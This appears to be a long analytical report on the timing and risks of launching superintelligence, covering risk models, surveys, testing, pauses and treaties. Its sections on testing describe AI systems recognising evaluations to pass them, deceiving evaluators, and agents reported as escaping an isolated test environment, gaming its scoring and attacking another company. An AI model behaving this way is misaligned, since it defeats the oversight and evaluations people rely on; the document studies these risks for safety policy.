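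Both mechanisms concern state risk, but the danger of launching AI is mostly transition risk. In a passage quoted by the business blog 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that running dangerous experiments sooner, with nothing else changed, leaves their total risk the same. But if doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth makes the transition riskier. In the example above, if doubling the pace tripled the yearly risk, the total would rise from 9.5% to about 14%. Rushed AI development could easily have this effect, since developers would have less time to study one system before building the next.

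In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) limited the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology equally. A company that makes AI more capable without making it correspondingly safer is not accelerating technology in this way. *Existential Risk and Growth* also acknowledges, in another version of its abstract, that the benefits could be outweighed by sufficiently extreme policy failures or by sufficiently large risks from the acceleration itself. The AI race might involve both. Growth theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that halting all technological progress would be safe, but little reason to launch a superintelligence early.

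Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also describes a case in which humanity may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe at any rate of growth, because larger economies create much more danger and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

### Whether the dangerous period would end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we live in a "time of perils", a period of high existential risk that will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or so. He argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that without such a fall, a high estimate of existential risk usually weakens the case for reducing it.

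Surviving the present danger is worth less in a more dangerous world, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to survive four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone would add half a century. If the risk were 2% per century, humanity could expect to survive 49 more centuries. Halving this century's risk would again add half a century, although it would lower the risk by one percentage point instead of ten.

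A launch would therefore have to reduce the risk permanently and almost to zero to get the enormous benefits of a long future. Binder's model assumes that success would do this. If success instead lowers the yearly risk from *h* to *h*₁, and humanity launches on the date that gives it the longest expected future, the threshold becomes (*h* − *h*₁)/(*h* + *r*), which has the same form as Bostrom's rule for people now alive. In the original example, if superintelligence only halved the danger from other sources, the threshold would fall from 2% to 1% and the wait would grow from 33 years to about 46. If it didn't reduce the danger at all, lowering existential risk would not be a reason to launch it.

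A forum *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad gives his objections to two hopes for a safer future. Growth may not bring safety, because it is uncertain whether more work on existential risk would be enough to control that risk, or whether societies would choose to do the work. Settling other planets would protect humanity from some disasters, but probably not from bioterrorism or misaligned AI, which he considers among the most worrying threats.

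Superintelligence might succeed where growth and space settlement fail, since it could invent defences that people can't. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate every other risk because it would be so intelligent. But alignment wouldn't ensure that it did so, because its makers and users might want it to win a war. If several rival governments had aligned superintelligences, each could use its own to build weapons that the others couldn't stop. If only one government had one, that government might be powerful enough to stop anyone from making a dangerous pathogen, but it could also use that power to rule everyone else permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

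### More danger before less

AI could also make the world more dangerous long before any superintelligence protects it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They also think rapid advances could upset the balance of power and make war between major powers more likely.

Advanced AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate even after a devastating attack. A paper by OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on underwater detection progress ten times as fast. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines has entered service, detection has advanced far beyond what navies planned for. If governments came to fear that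 an enemy could find their submarines, they might be quicker to use their nuclear weapons in a crisis.

A rise in *h*, the annual risk from other sources, makes launching a superintelligence more attractive. Suppose that weaker AI triples *h* from 0.1% to 0.3%. By Binder's rule, with *p* starting at 10% and *r* at 5%, the threshold rises from 2% to about 6% and the wait shrinks from 33 years to 11. But humanity's total risk rises from about 5% to 9%, even if it launches at the best time. So even if AI has made the world so dangerous that only a superintelligence can save it, that doesn't show that building the weaker systems was a good idea.

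Stopping at weaker AI systems would leave the danger from those systems in place. Gan applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI. Training a more capable model brings a transition risk, which a pause avoids while it lasts. But models already in use carry a state risk, because they could act against their developers' intentions and have more chances to do so the longer they are used. Slowing development without stopping it leaves the world exposed to each level of AI for longer.

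Weaker AI could also protect people, for example by helping scientists detect a new pathogen, design a vaccine or repair vulnerable software. If such tools lowered the annual risk from other sources, from Ord's 0.09% to the tournament experts' 0.02%, the best time to wait before deploying superintelligence would grow from 35 years to 64, and humanity would be safer throughout. Superintelligence might protect people better, but only that extra protection can justify the extra risk. The extra protection may be smallest against nuclear war, because the physical means of avoiding catastrophe already exist and the main obstacle is that governments don't trust one another.

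A superintelligence can protect humanity only if the launch succeeds. If the launch failed but left people alive, they could be less safe than if they had never launched, because they might have given the system control of their biological and computer defences. They would then face both the AI and the old dangers with weaker protection. Binder's model leaves out this possibility because, in it, every launch either ends all danger or destroys humanity.

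Under Binder's rule, a selfish actor might also accept much more risk than humanity should. With *r* at 5%, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies would launch at any *p* below about 17%. If safety work lowered *p* from 25% to 15%, the government would launch, even though humanity, facing a yearly risk of 0.1%, would do better to wait another forty years.

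## Deciding when the probability is unknown and the step is irreversible

Each tolerable risk calculated so far is meant to be compared with *p*, but nobody knows *p*. Informed guesses range from almost zero to more than half.

### What the surveys asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from the 2023 survey about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

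In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median answer as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". That overstates the result, because the question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on a different question, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Many catastrophes of that size would leave most people alive.

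In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, meant extinction when he put the risk from AI above 10% within a decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

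*p* is the risk if somebody launches a superintelligence, so even an estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction is not an estimate of *p*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes extinction this century and a 50% chance that anybody launches a superintelligence in that time. If all the danger comes from a launch, their *p* is 20%.

The answers also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question, but the respondents were people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. AI researchers also choose whether to respond, and only about a tenth of those contacted took part in the 2024 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic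 Risks* that he had refused to take part in an earlier round because many questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Even if a perfect sample removed both biases, the surveys would still measure only opinion.

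### Why nobody can count the failures

Forecasters can check some estimates against history. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a major natural pandemic within ten years at 22%. By its count there had been four in the previous hundred years, which implies about 34%, so the forecast was a little low but not absurd. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so forecasters can't check estimates about it in the same way.

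A record of successful launches would do little to show that *p* is low. As a rule of thumb, if something has worked *n* times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 1% would therefore take about 300 successful launches of comparable systems, each of which would put everyone at risk. Developers have already released many models safely, but those models were too weak to kill everyone. Survivors would also find no extinctions in the record, however high the true risk was.

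In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents a 10% risk of catastrophe as a measurement, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%. Somebody still has to decide whether to launch, even without a measured probability.

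Researchers can at least test parts of the scenario. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus requires so many steps in the right order that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed. Experiments can show how much AI helps with those steps. The results should change people's estimates of *p*, although they can't determine it.

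### Averages, worst cases and ceilings

Suppose five experts put *p* at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and a decision-maker finds them equally credible. These estimates are invented, but real ones vary about as widely.

The simplest approach is to average the five experts' estimates, which gives 17.2%. If each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, that average is the probability that a launch kills everyone. For a single choice between launching now and never launching, life expectancy is the same whether the 17.2% comes from five conflicting estimates or one known risk.

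The most pessimistic expert contributes 12 of those 17.2 points. Samotsvety combined its pandemic forecasts with a geometric mean, which gives very high estimates less influence. The geometric mean here would be 3.6%, below the 4.9% limit in Jones's growth model. A geometric mean makes sense if the experts have the same evidence and differ because of errors of judgement. If they disagree because they believe different theories of how AI works, and one of those theories is right, the ordinary average is better.

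Many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. A decision-maker can reflect this caution by giving extra weight to the worst credible estimate. Giving half the weight to the worst estimate, 60%, and half to the average gives 38.6%.

A fixed ceiling on risk, by contrast, ignores the benefits. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, held that existential risk should be negligible, meaning below 0.001% per century. The Center's guide *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts a permanent dystopia as an existential risk, so this ceiling covers more than *p*.

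The table applies each rule to the five estimates. The 97% limit comes from Bostrom's simplest model. The 44% and 28% limits come from adding a 3% discount rate, with different assumptions about when people would otherwise die. The 4.9% limit is Jones's.

| Rule | Risk used | Limit of 97% | Limit of 44% | Limit of 28% | Limit of 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.2% | Launch | Launch | Launch | Don't launch |
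| Half weight on the worst estimate | 38.6% | Launch | Launch | Don't launch | Don't launch |
| Worst estimate only | 60% | Launch | Don't launch | Don't launch | Don't launch |
| Ceiling of 0.001% | Any of the five | Don't launch | Don't launch | Don't launch | Don't launch |

Apart from the ceiling, the rules give different answers only at the middle limits. Someone who accepts Bostrom's simplest model would launch even if the worst estimate were correct, while someone who accepts Jones's limit would refuse to launch even when using the ordinary average.

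Rules that focus on the worst estimate depend heavily on who counts as credible. If a sixth expert said 99%, the average would rise only to 31%, but the worst-case rule would now forbid a launch even at the 97% limit. A decision-maker also has to apply the rule to both options, because considering the worst case only for AI prejudges the comparison. The worst credible forecast for a world without advanced AI might include a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

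The 0.001% ceiling is hard to defend on a person-affecting view. A launch with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone would exceed it tenfold, but the expected deaths would number about 820,000, roughly as many as die of ordinary causes every five days. Even on an impersonal view, waiting to meet the ceiling can increase the total risk. If *p* starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its value each year, it takes about 180 years to reach 0.001%. By Ord's estimate, humanity would meanwhile face a risk of about 15% from everything except AI, which is more than the 10% risk of launching immediately.

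A defender could reply that a ceiling is valuable because it doesn't depend on such calculations. A developer who wants to launch can usually find a generous estimate of the benefits and a low estimate of the risk, and a fixed limit at least makes the benefits irrelevant to the decision. But the ceiling amounts to a ban for now, because the developer would have to prove that the risk is below one in 100,000 when nobody can yet prove that it is below one in ten.

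### The value of being able to change course

These rules are for someone who has to decide today, but it may be possible to learn more first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but they may never be able to restore it once it is developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more about the consequences, preserving the area is worth more than a calculation from today's average estimates suggests. This additional worth is often called option value. The economist Claude Henry independently published a similar result the same year.

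Suppose a system's catastrophe probability is either 2% or 60%, with equal chances, and a year of study would reveal which. Nothing the researchers do lowers either risk. With the death rates in Bostrom's model and a 3% discount, never launching is worth 18.2 discounted years of life per person and a successful launch is worth 32.6. The choices then compare as follows:

- launching today, at an average risk of 31%, is worth 22.5 years
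- waiting a year and then launching whatever the study finds is worth 22.2 years
- waiting a year and launching only if the risk is 2% is worth 24.7 years

The year of study is worthwhile only because its findings could lead people to cancel the launch. Without the discount, people choosing between launching and never launching would launch whether the probability was 2% or 60%, so they would have no reason to wait for the result.

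Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. About 62 million people would die during the year of study, and its findings would come too late for them, so waiting is not harmless. But the example already includes those deaths, at more than three times their real rate, and waiting is still the better choice. Waiting is sometimes justified, but only when the information gained is worth the lives lost in the meantime.

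The reply is much weaker against the point about extinction. A year's delay denies fewer than one person in a hundred the chance of a longer life, and everyone else can still launch, wait longer or give up. Extinction denies everyone that chance and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. This is much more than a difference of scale for someone who counts later generations. Even for someone who counts only people now alive, killing everyone would equal about 130 years of deaths at today's rate.

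### A launch that depends on test results

Bostrom includes this kind of learning in his safety-testing model. When AGI is ready to deploy, the decision-maker knows only that the probability of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and considers each equally likely, for an average of 50%. Safety work then reduces the true risk on the schedule from his multiphase model, quickly at first and slowly later.

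Developers test the system each time its risk has fallen by 20% since the previous test. Its chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone fails the test 40% of the time. At Bostrom's initial rate of progress, the first test comes about ten weeks into the pause, when the seven possible risks have fallen by a fifth and average 40%.

If the system passes, the decision-maker updates each possibility's probability by multiplying its prior by the chance of a pass under that possibility, then dividing by the overall chance of a pass, which is 60%. The updated probability of the safest possibility is (1/7 × 0.992) / 0.60, or 23.6%. Bostrom gives the rule, and the table shows the calculation.

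| Risk when AGI is ready | Risk at the first test | Chance of passing | Probability before the test | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| 5% | 4% | 96% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| 20% | 16% | 84% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 76% | 24% | 14.3% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 14.3% | 5.0% |

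Passing the test lowers the average risk from 40% to about 24%, whereas failing would have raised it to 64%. A second pass about five months later would lower it to 13%, compared with 32% if nobody had tested the system.

At each point, the decision-maker either launches or continues working, whichever has the higher expected value. Bostrom finds that the best policy is usually to launch within a year or two, or later if the system starts out very dangerous. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer. The gains are small, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. A system with a 10% risk passes a test nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single test barely distinguishes them.

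Bostrom's tests are better than real ones in one respect, because no real test has a failure rate equal to the chance of extinction. A real test might measure whether a model will help make a weapon or disobey an instruction in a simulation, and someone then has to guess what the result implies about *p*.

### If the system recognises the test

Anthropic found that one version of Claude could sometimes tell when it was being tested, and TVW mentions reports of other models trying to deceive their evaluators. Suppose that, in Bostrom's model, systems with the three highest risks always recognise the test and behave well, while the other four pass or fail as before. A pass would then raise the average risk from 40% to 41%, because the most dangerous systems would be certain to pass. Anyone who took the pass at face value would think the risk had fallen to 24%. A failure would lower the average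 to 31%, because it would rule out the three highest risks.

If the dangerous systems recognised only half of the tests, a pass would still lower the average risk to 34%, but the test would be much less useful. Repeating it might not help, since a system that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. Researchers would need evidence that is harder to fake, for example from the system's internal workings.

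AI systems can also interfere with the tests they are given. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to an investigation described by SMARTmania, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. Bostrom assumes in his model that testing is harmless. If a system powerful enough to kill everyone escaped in the same way, testing it could have the same effect as launching it.

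### If nobody acts on a failure

Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a company launches after the first test regardless of the result, the average risk at launch is 40%, the same as without testing. If it launches at that point only if the system passes, the average risk is 24%.

A company can also ignore failures less openly, by repeating a test until the system passes. If the results are independent, a system with a 64% chance of failing each test has an 89% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Anyone who hears only about the pass will badly underestimate the danger.

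Outside testers could help prevent this, but they depend on the companies they examine. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research. That may be true, but outsiders who can't check the evidence have much less reason to change their estimates of the risk.

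## Whether a pause would work in practice

In Bostrom's timing models, a single decision-maker sets the launch date. In reality, companies and governments want different dates, and none of them controls the rest. A government that wanted an eight-year delay could pass a law or sign a treaty, but the resulting delay might last six months or forever. A badly managed attempt could make the launch later and more dangerous.

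### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of AI. In many of them, AI research moves to less careful developers. If one country's companies stop, researchers may continue in secret or in states that cooperate less. If the pause exempts national security, the research may continue in the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

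Computing power, or compute, could also pile up during the pause. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months however the company uses it. After a year's halt, the company would have four times as much and could do research twice as fast. Development that would have taken 18 months would take about 11, so the twelve-month pause would delay completion by only about five months. These figures are this report's calculations from Gan's assumptions. People would also have less time to adjust to each new level of AI. But the company could keep to the original 18-month schedule using a quarter of the usual share of its compute, and use the rest for safety. The stockpile is therefore much more dangerous if all restrictions end with the pause.

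Enforcing a pause could concentrate power. A government that wants to stop all large AI projects has to know who owns the necessary chips and what they are doing with them. Bostrom fears that the agency with this knowledge could push the world towards totalitarianism.

A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may postpone it again. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but perhaps not if a single company or international body controlled the timing.

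The other items on his list are mostly political. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave the warnings lose credibility. But Bostrom grants that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research.

These dangers don't all apply to the same pause, because work moves elsewhere when enforcement is weak, while tyranny and a permanent pause are dangers of strong enforcement. Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers is, so his list doesn't show that attempts to pause do more harm than good on average. Suppose an attempt would lower *p* from 20% to 12% if it worked and raise it to 26% if it backfired. It would lower the average risk if its chance of working were above 43%. Someone who also counts deaths during the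 delay would need a higher chance of success to favor the attempt.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of pausing.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead is too short to be much use |
| A national moratorium | A change of policy | Work shifts to the military or abroad, or the halt lasts too long |
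| An international ban | A new agreement, or the collapse of the old one | Secret projects if enforcement is weak, a permanent ban or global tyranny if it is strong |

He finds the developer's own pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. If the danger is obvious, the competitor that catches up may agree to stop too. However, the leading developers are at most a few months apart. Even a pause that short would help, because at the rates of safety progress he assumes, the first 3.6 months of work on a finished system would remove about 30% of the risk.

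A national moratorium could last longer. Bostrom thinks officials who impose one for technical reasons can lift it when those reasons no longer apply, but that lifting it would be harder if it came from a mass movement that had made superintelligence itself unacceptable. A government could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard. He thinks this might be better in theory, but it would be hard to write a precise enough standard.

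A complete international ban with inspections would close the military loophole. But if the ban lasted too long, no country would be free to continue developing AI and show that the ban was a mistake. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle.

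### What a year's delay could guarantee

People who want to slow AI usually promise to keep the danger below some limit without letting a rival get ahead. In Gan's model, a regulator can guarantee both only if safety research is productive enough.

The model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of control whether or not everyone dies. The regulator promises a monthly risk ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies and a deadline that lets development run at most twelve months late.

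Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if the company used all its compute for safety, for a total of a little over 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the permitted delay, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Even that is optimistic, because a company using all its compute for safety could not develop the system.

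Gan then describes a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone. It then develops AI on the original schedule, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

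The main inputs are judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months and the 75%. It also judged that outside assessors and a government cap on risk would lower the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and works backwards to get the productivity of safety research. The 8% therefore follows from these guesses and is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules, and that lessons from weaker systems protect people equally well from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the policy would need research to be more productive than he assumes.

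The ceiling is also quite loose. A year at the ceiling would carry a risk of about 45%, and the policy's risk is much lower only because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. Even a risk of 8% is four times the maximum Aaronson would accept.

Gan's results also conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. Under Gan's usual assumptions, a twelve-month pause for safety work helps most at the beginning, when it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Near the end, the company would already have a dangerous system while it waited, and most of the risk that new knowledge could have prevented would have passed. Starting the pause around the ninth month is better only if safety research triples in productivity as AI advances and half of what people learned early on stops being useful. Even then, the later pause lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. The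 disagreement is largely about whether a finished system is dangerous before its launch. Bostrom's models leave that danger out, which makes a late pause look safer.

### If someone else would build it anyway

A pause by one country or company does little good if another carries on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that most critics of a ban on superintelligence argue that such a ban isn't feasible.

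1. If one country stops, a rival will build superintelligence anyway.
2. The country that stopped then loses the advantages of being first, and a loss of control by its rival would still be a disaster for it.
3. So each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.
4. So no pause will last, even if every country would prefer one.

People make the same argument about companies. Elon Musk has indicated he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

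A pause by one country would be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could stop for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the leading country could pause for twelve months, even though its rival also starts six months behind. The pause can outlast the lead because the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to copy. In the same example, some rules that make the leading country's AI safer also raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader just as its rival is reaching the most dangerous stage.

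Roussel and colleagues dispute the third step. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and if the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control of the AI. Suppose the states are equally strong and the winner takes everything. Count defeat as 0 and a safe victory as 1. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, its formulas give these results:

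- If loss of control is less bad than −1.6, both states race.
- If it is between −1.6 and −8.9, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does, but will race if the other races.
- If it is worse than −8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

(The thresholds are new calculations.) A government that thought human extinction only slightly worse than defeat by a rival would therefore race. If it thought the gap between defeat and extinction was twice the gap between victory and defeat, it would want to pause, provided it could trust the rival to pause too. The main weakness of the argument that someone else will build the AI anyway is that it assumes racing is best whatever the rival does. For a government that would prefer a mutual pause, racing is best only if the rival races.

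Unequal strength makes a pause harder to achieve. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice. The weaker state would keep racing unless the payoff from loss of control was below about −3.6. The stronger state would stop once that payoff fell below about −1.4, even if its rival kept racing. Between those values, the stronger state would pause and the weaker one would race to overtake it.

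The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger. It also treats the 15% risk as a fact that both governments accept. If racing carried only a 5% risk, equally strong states would need to rate loss of control at −2.9 or worse, instead of −1.6, for a joint pause to last. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control is growing. But public fear doesn't always change what governments do, and they admit there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

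### How long an agreement could last

Even if two governments both prefer a joint pause, each has to check that the other isn't cheating. In Gan's paper on agreements, a pause can last as long as both countries gain more from cooperating than they lose through the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret project. Sustaining the pause gets harder over time, because compute keeps growing while AI capabilities don't. A country that cheats after two years has much more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it reaches the leader's level sooner.

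In his example, the weaker country would initially need twelve months to catch up in secret, but less than six after two years of the pause. Once the time falls below about seven months, which happens after 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs too much and the agreement can no longer hold. If both countries also carry out matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

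These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Governments might care more about the military secrets that inspectors could learn. But the example shows that a longer agreement would need to control the growth of compute as well as its use.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would achieve much of this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Even the upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 leading AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored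 facility. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and send inspectors to check their use. People could keep using today's AI.

Controlling chips makes sense because advanced AI needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the treaty would also ban some AI research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover violations. A research group is much easier to hide than a data centre, and over a long ban, hidden research could matter more than the chips.

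The treaty could last for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and opening some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course does. They also say governments don't yet have the political will for it. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for people alive today would want a much shorter ban, but could use the same inspections to enforce it.

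### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking for one. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

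He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people effectively or act on their own, so studying them to prevent this would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, learn more about what happens inside their models and test them for longer.

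Amodei's plan, which would let companies keep training models, begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, Amodei wants to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft.

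*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's proposal, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The objection is understandable, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its lead. The two governments later agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down.

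The developers' support weakens the claim that nobody can stop racing. If the heads of the leading companies all want a slower pace, at least some of the pressure to race comes from each not trusting the others to slow down. Evaluators could help reduce that distrust, but they can't help much if a government wants to win the race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. They would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and set a pace for the most advanced systems. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second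 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project's reply, Lifland (2026) says he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

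Much of this disagreement depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan could not measure. By his minimum condition, one extra year is enough to keep the risk below his ceiling only if research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and two extra years only if it is at least 41% as productive. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay would have to be more than four years, even with every chip devoted to safety. (The last two figures are new calculations.) Amodei's extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk in the first two cases. In the third, Lifland would be right that no country could wait long enough alone.

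## Who gains, who bears the risk and who has agreed

A delay of a few years suits some people much better than others. Bostrom's main models average over everyone alive, so they don't show that the same launch can be a good bet for an old person and a bad one for a young person.

### How the trade differs by age and health

According to recent US life tables, a 20-year-old can expect to live about 59 more years and an 80-year-old about nine. Suppose a third, gravely ill person can expect one more year. The table shows the highest immediate risk of death at which each would gain from a launch. It applies the go/no-go comparison to one person at a time and assumes that each has a fixed number of years left.

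| Person | Years left without AI | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 59 | 25% | 96% | 15% |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 69% | 99% | 76% |
| Gravely ill person | 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 97% |

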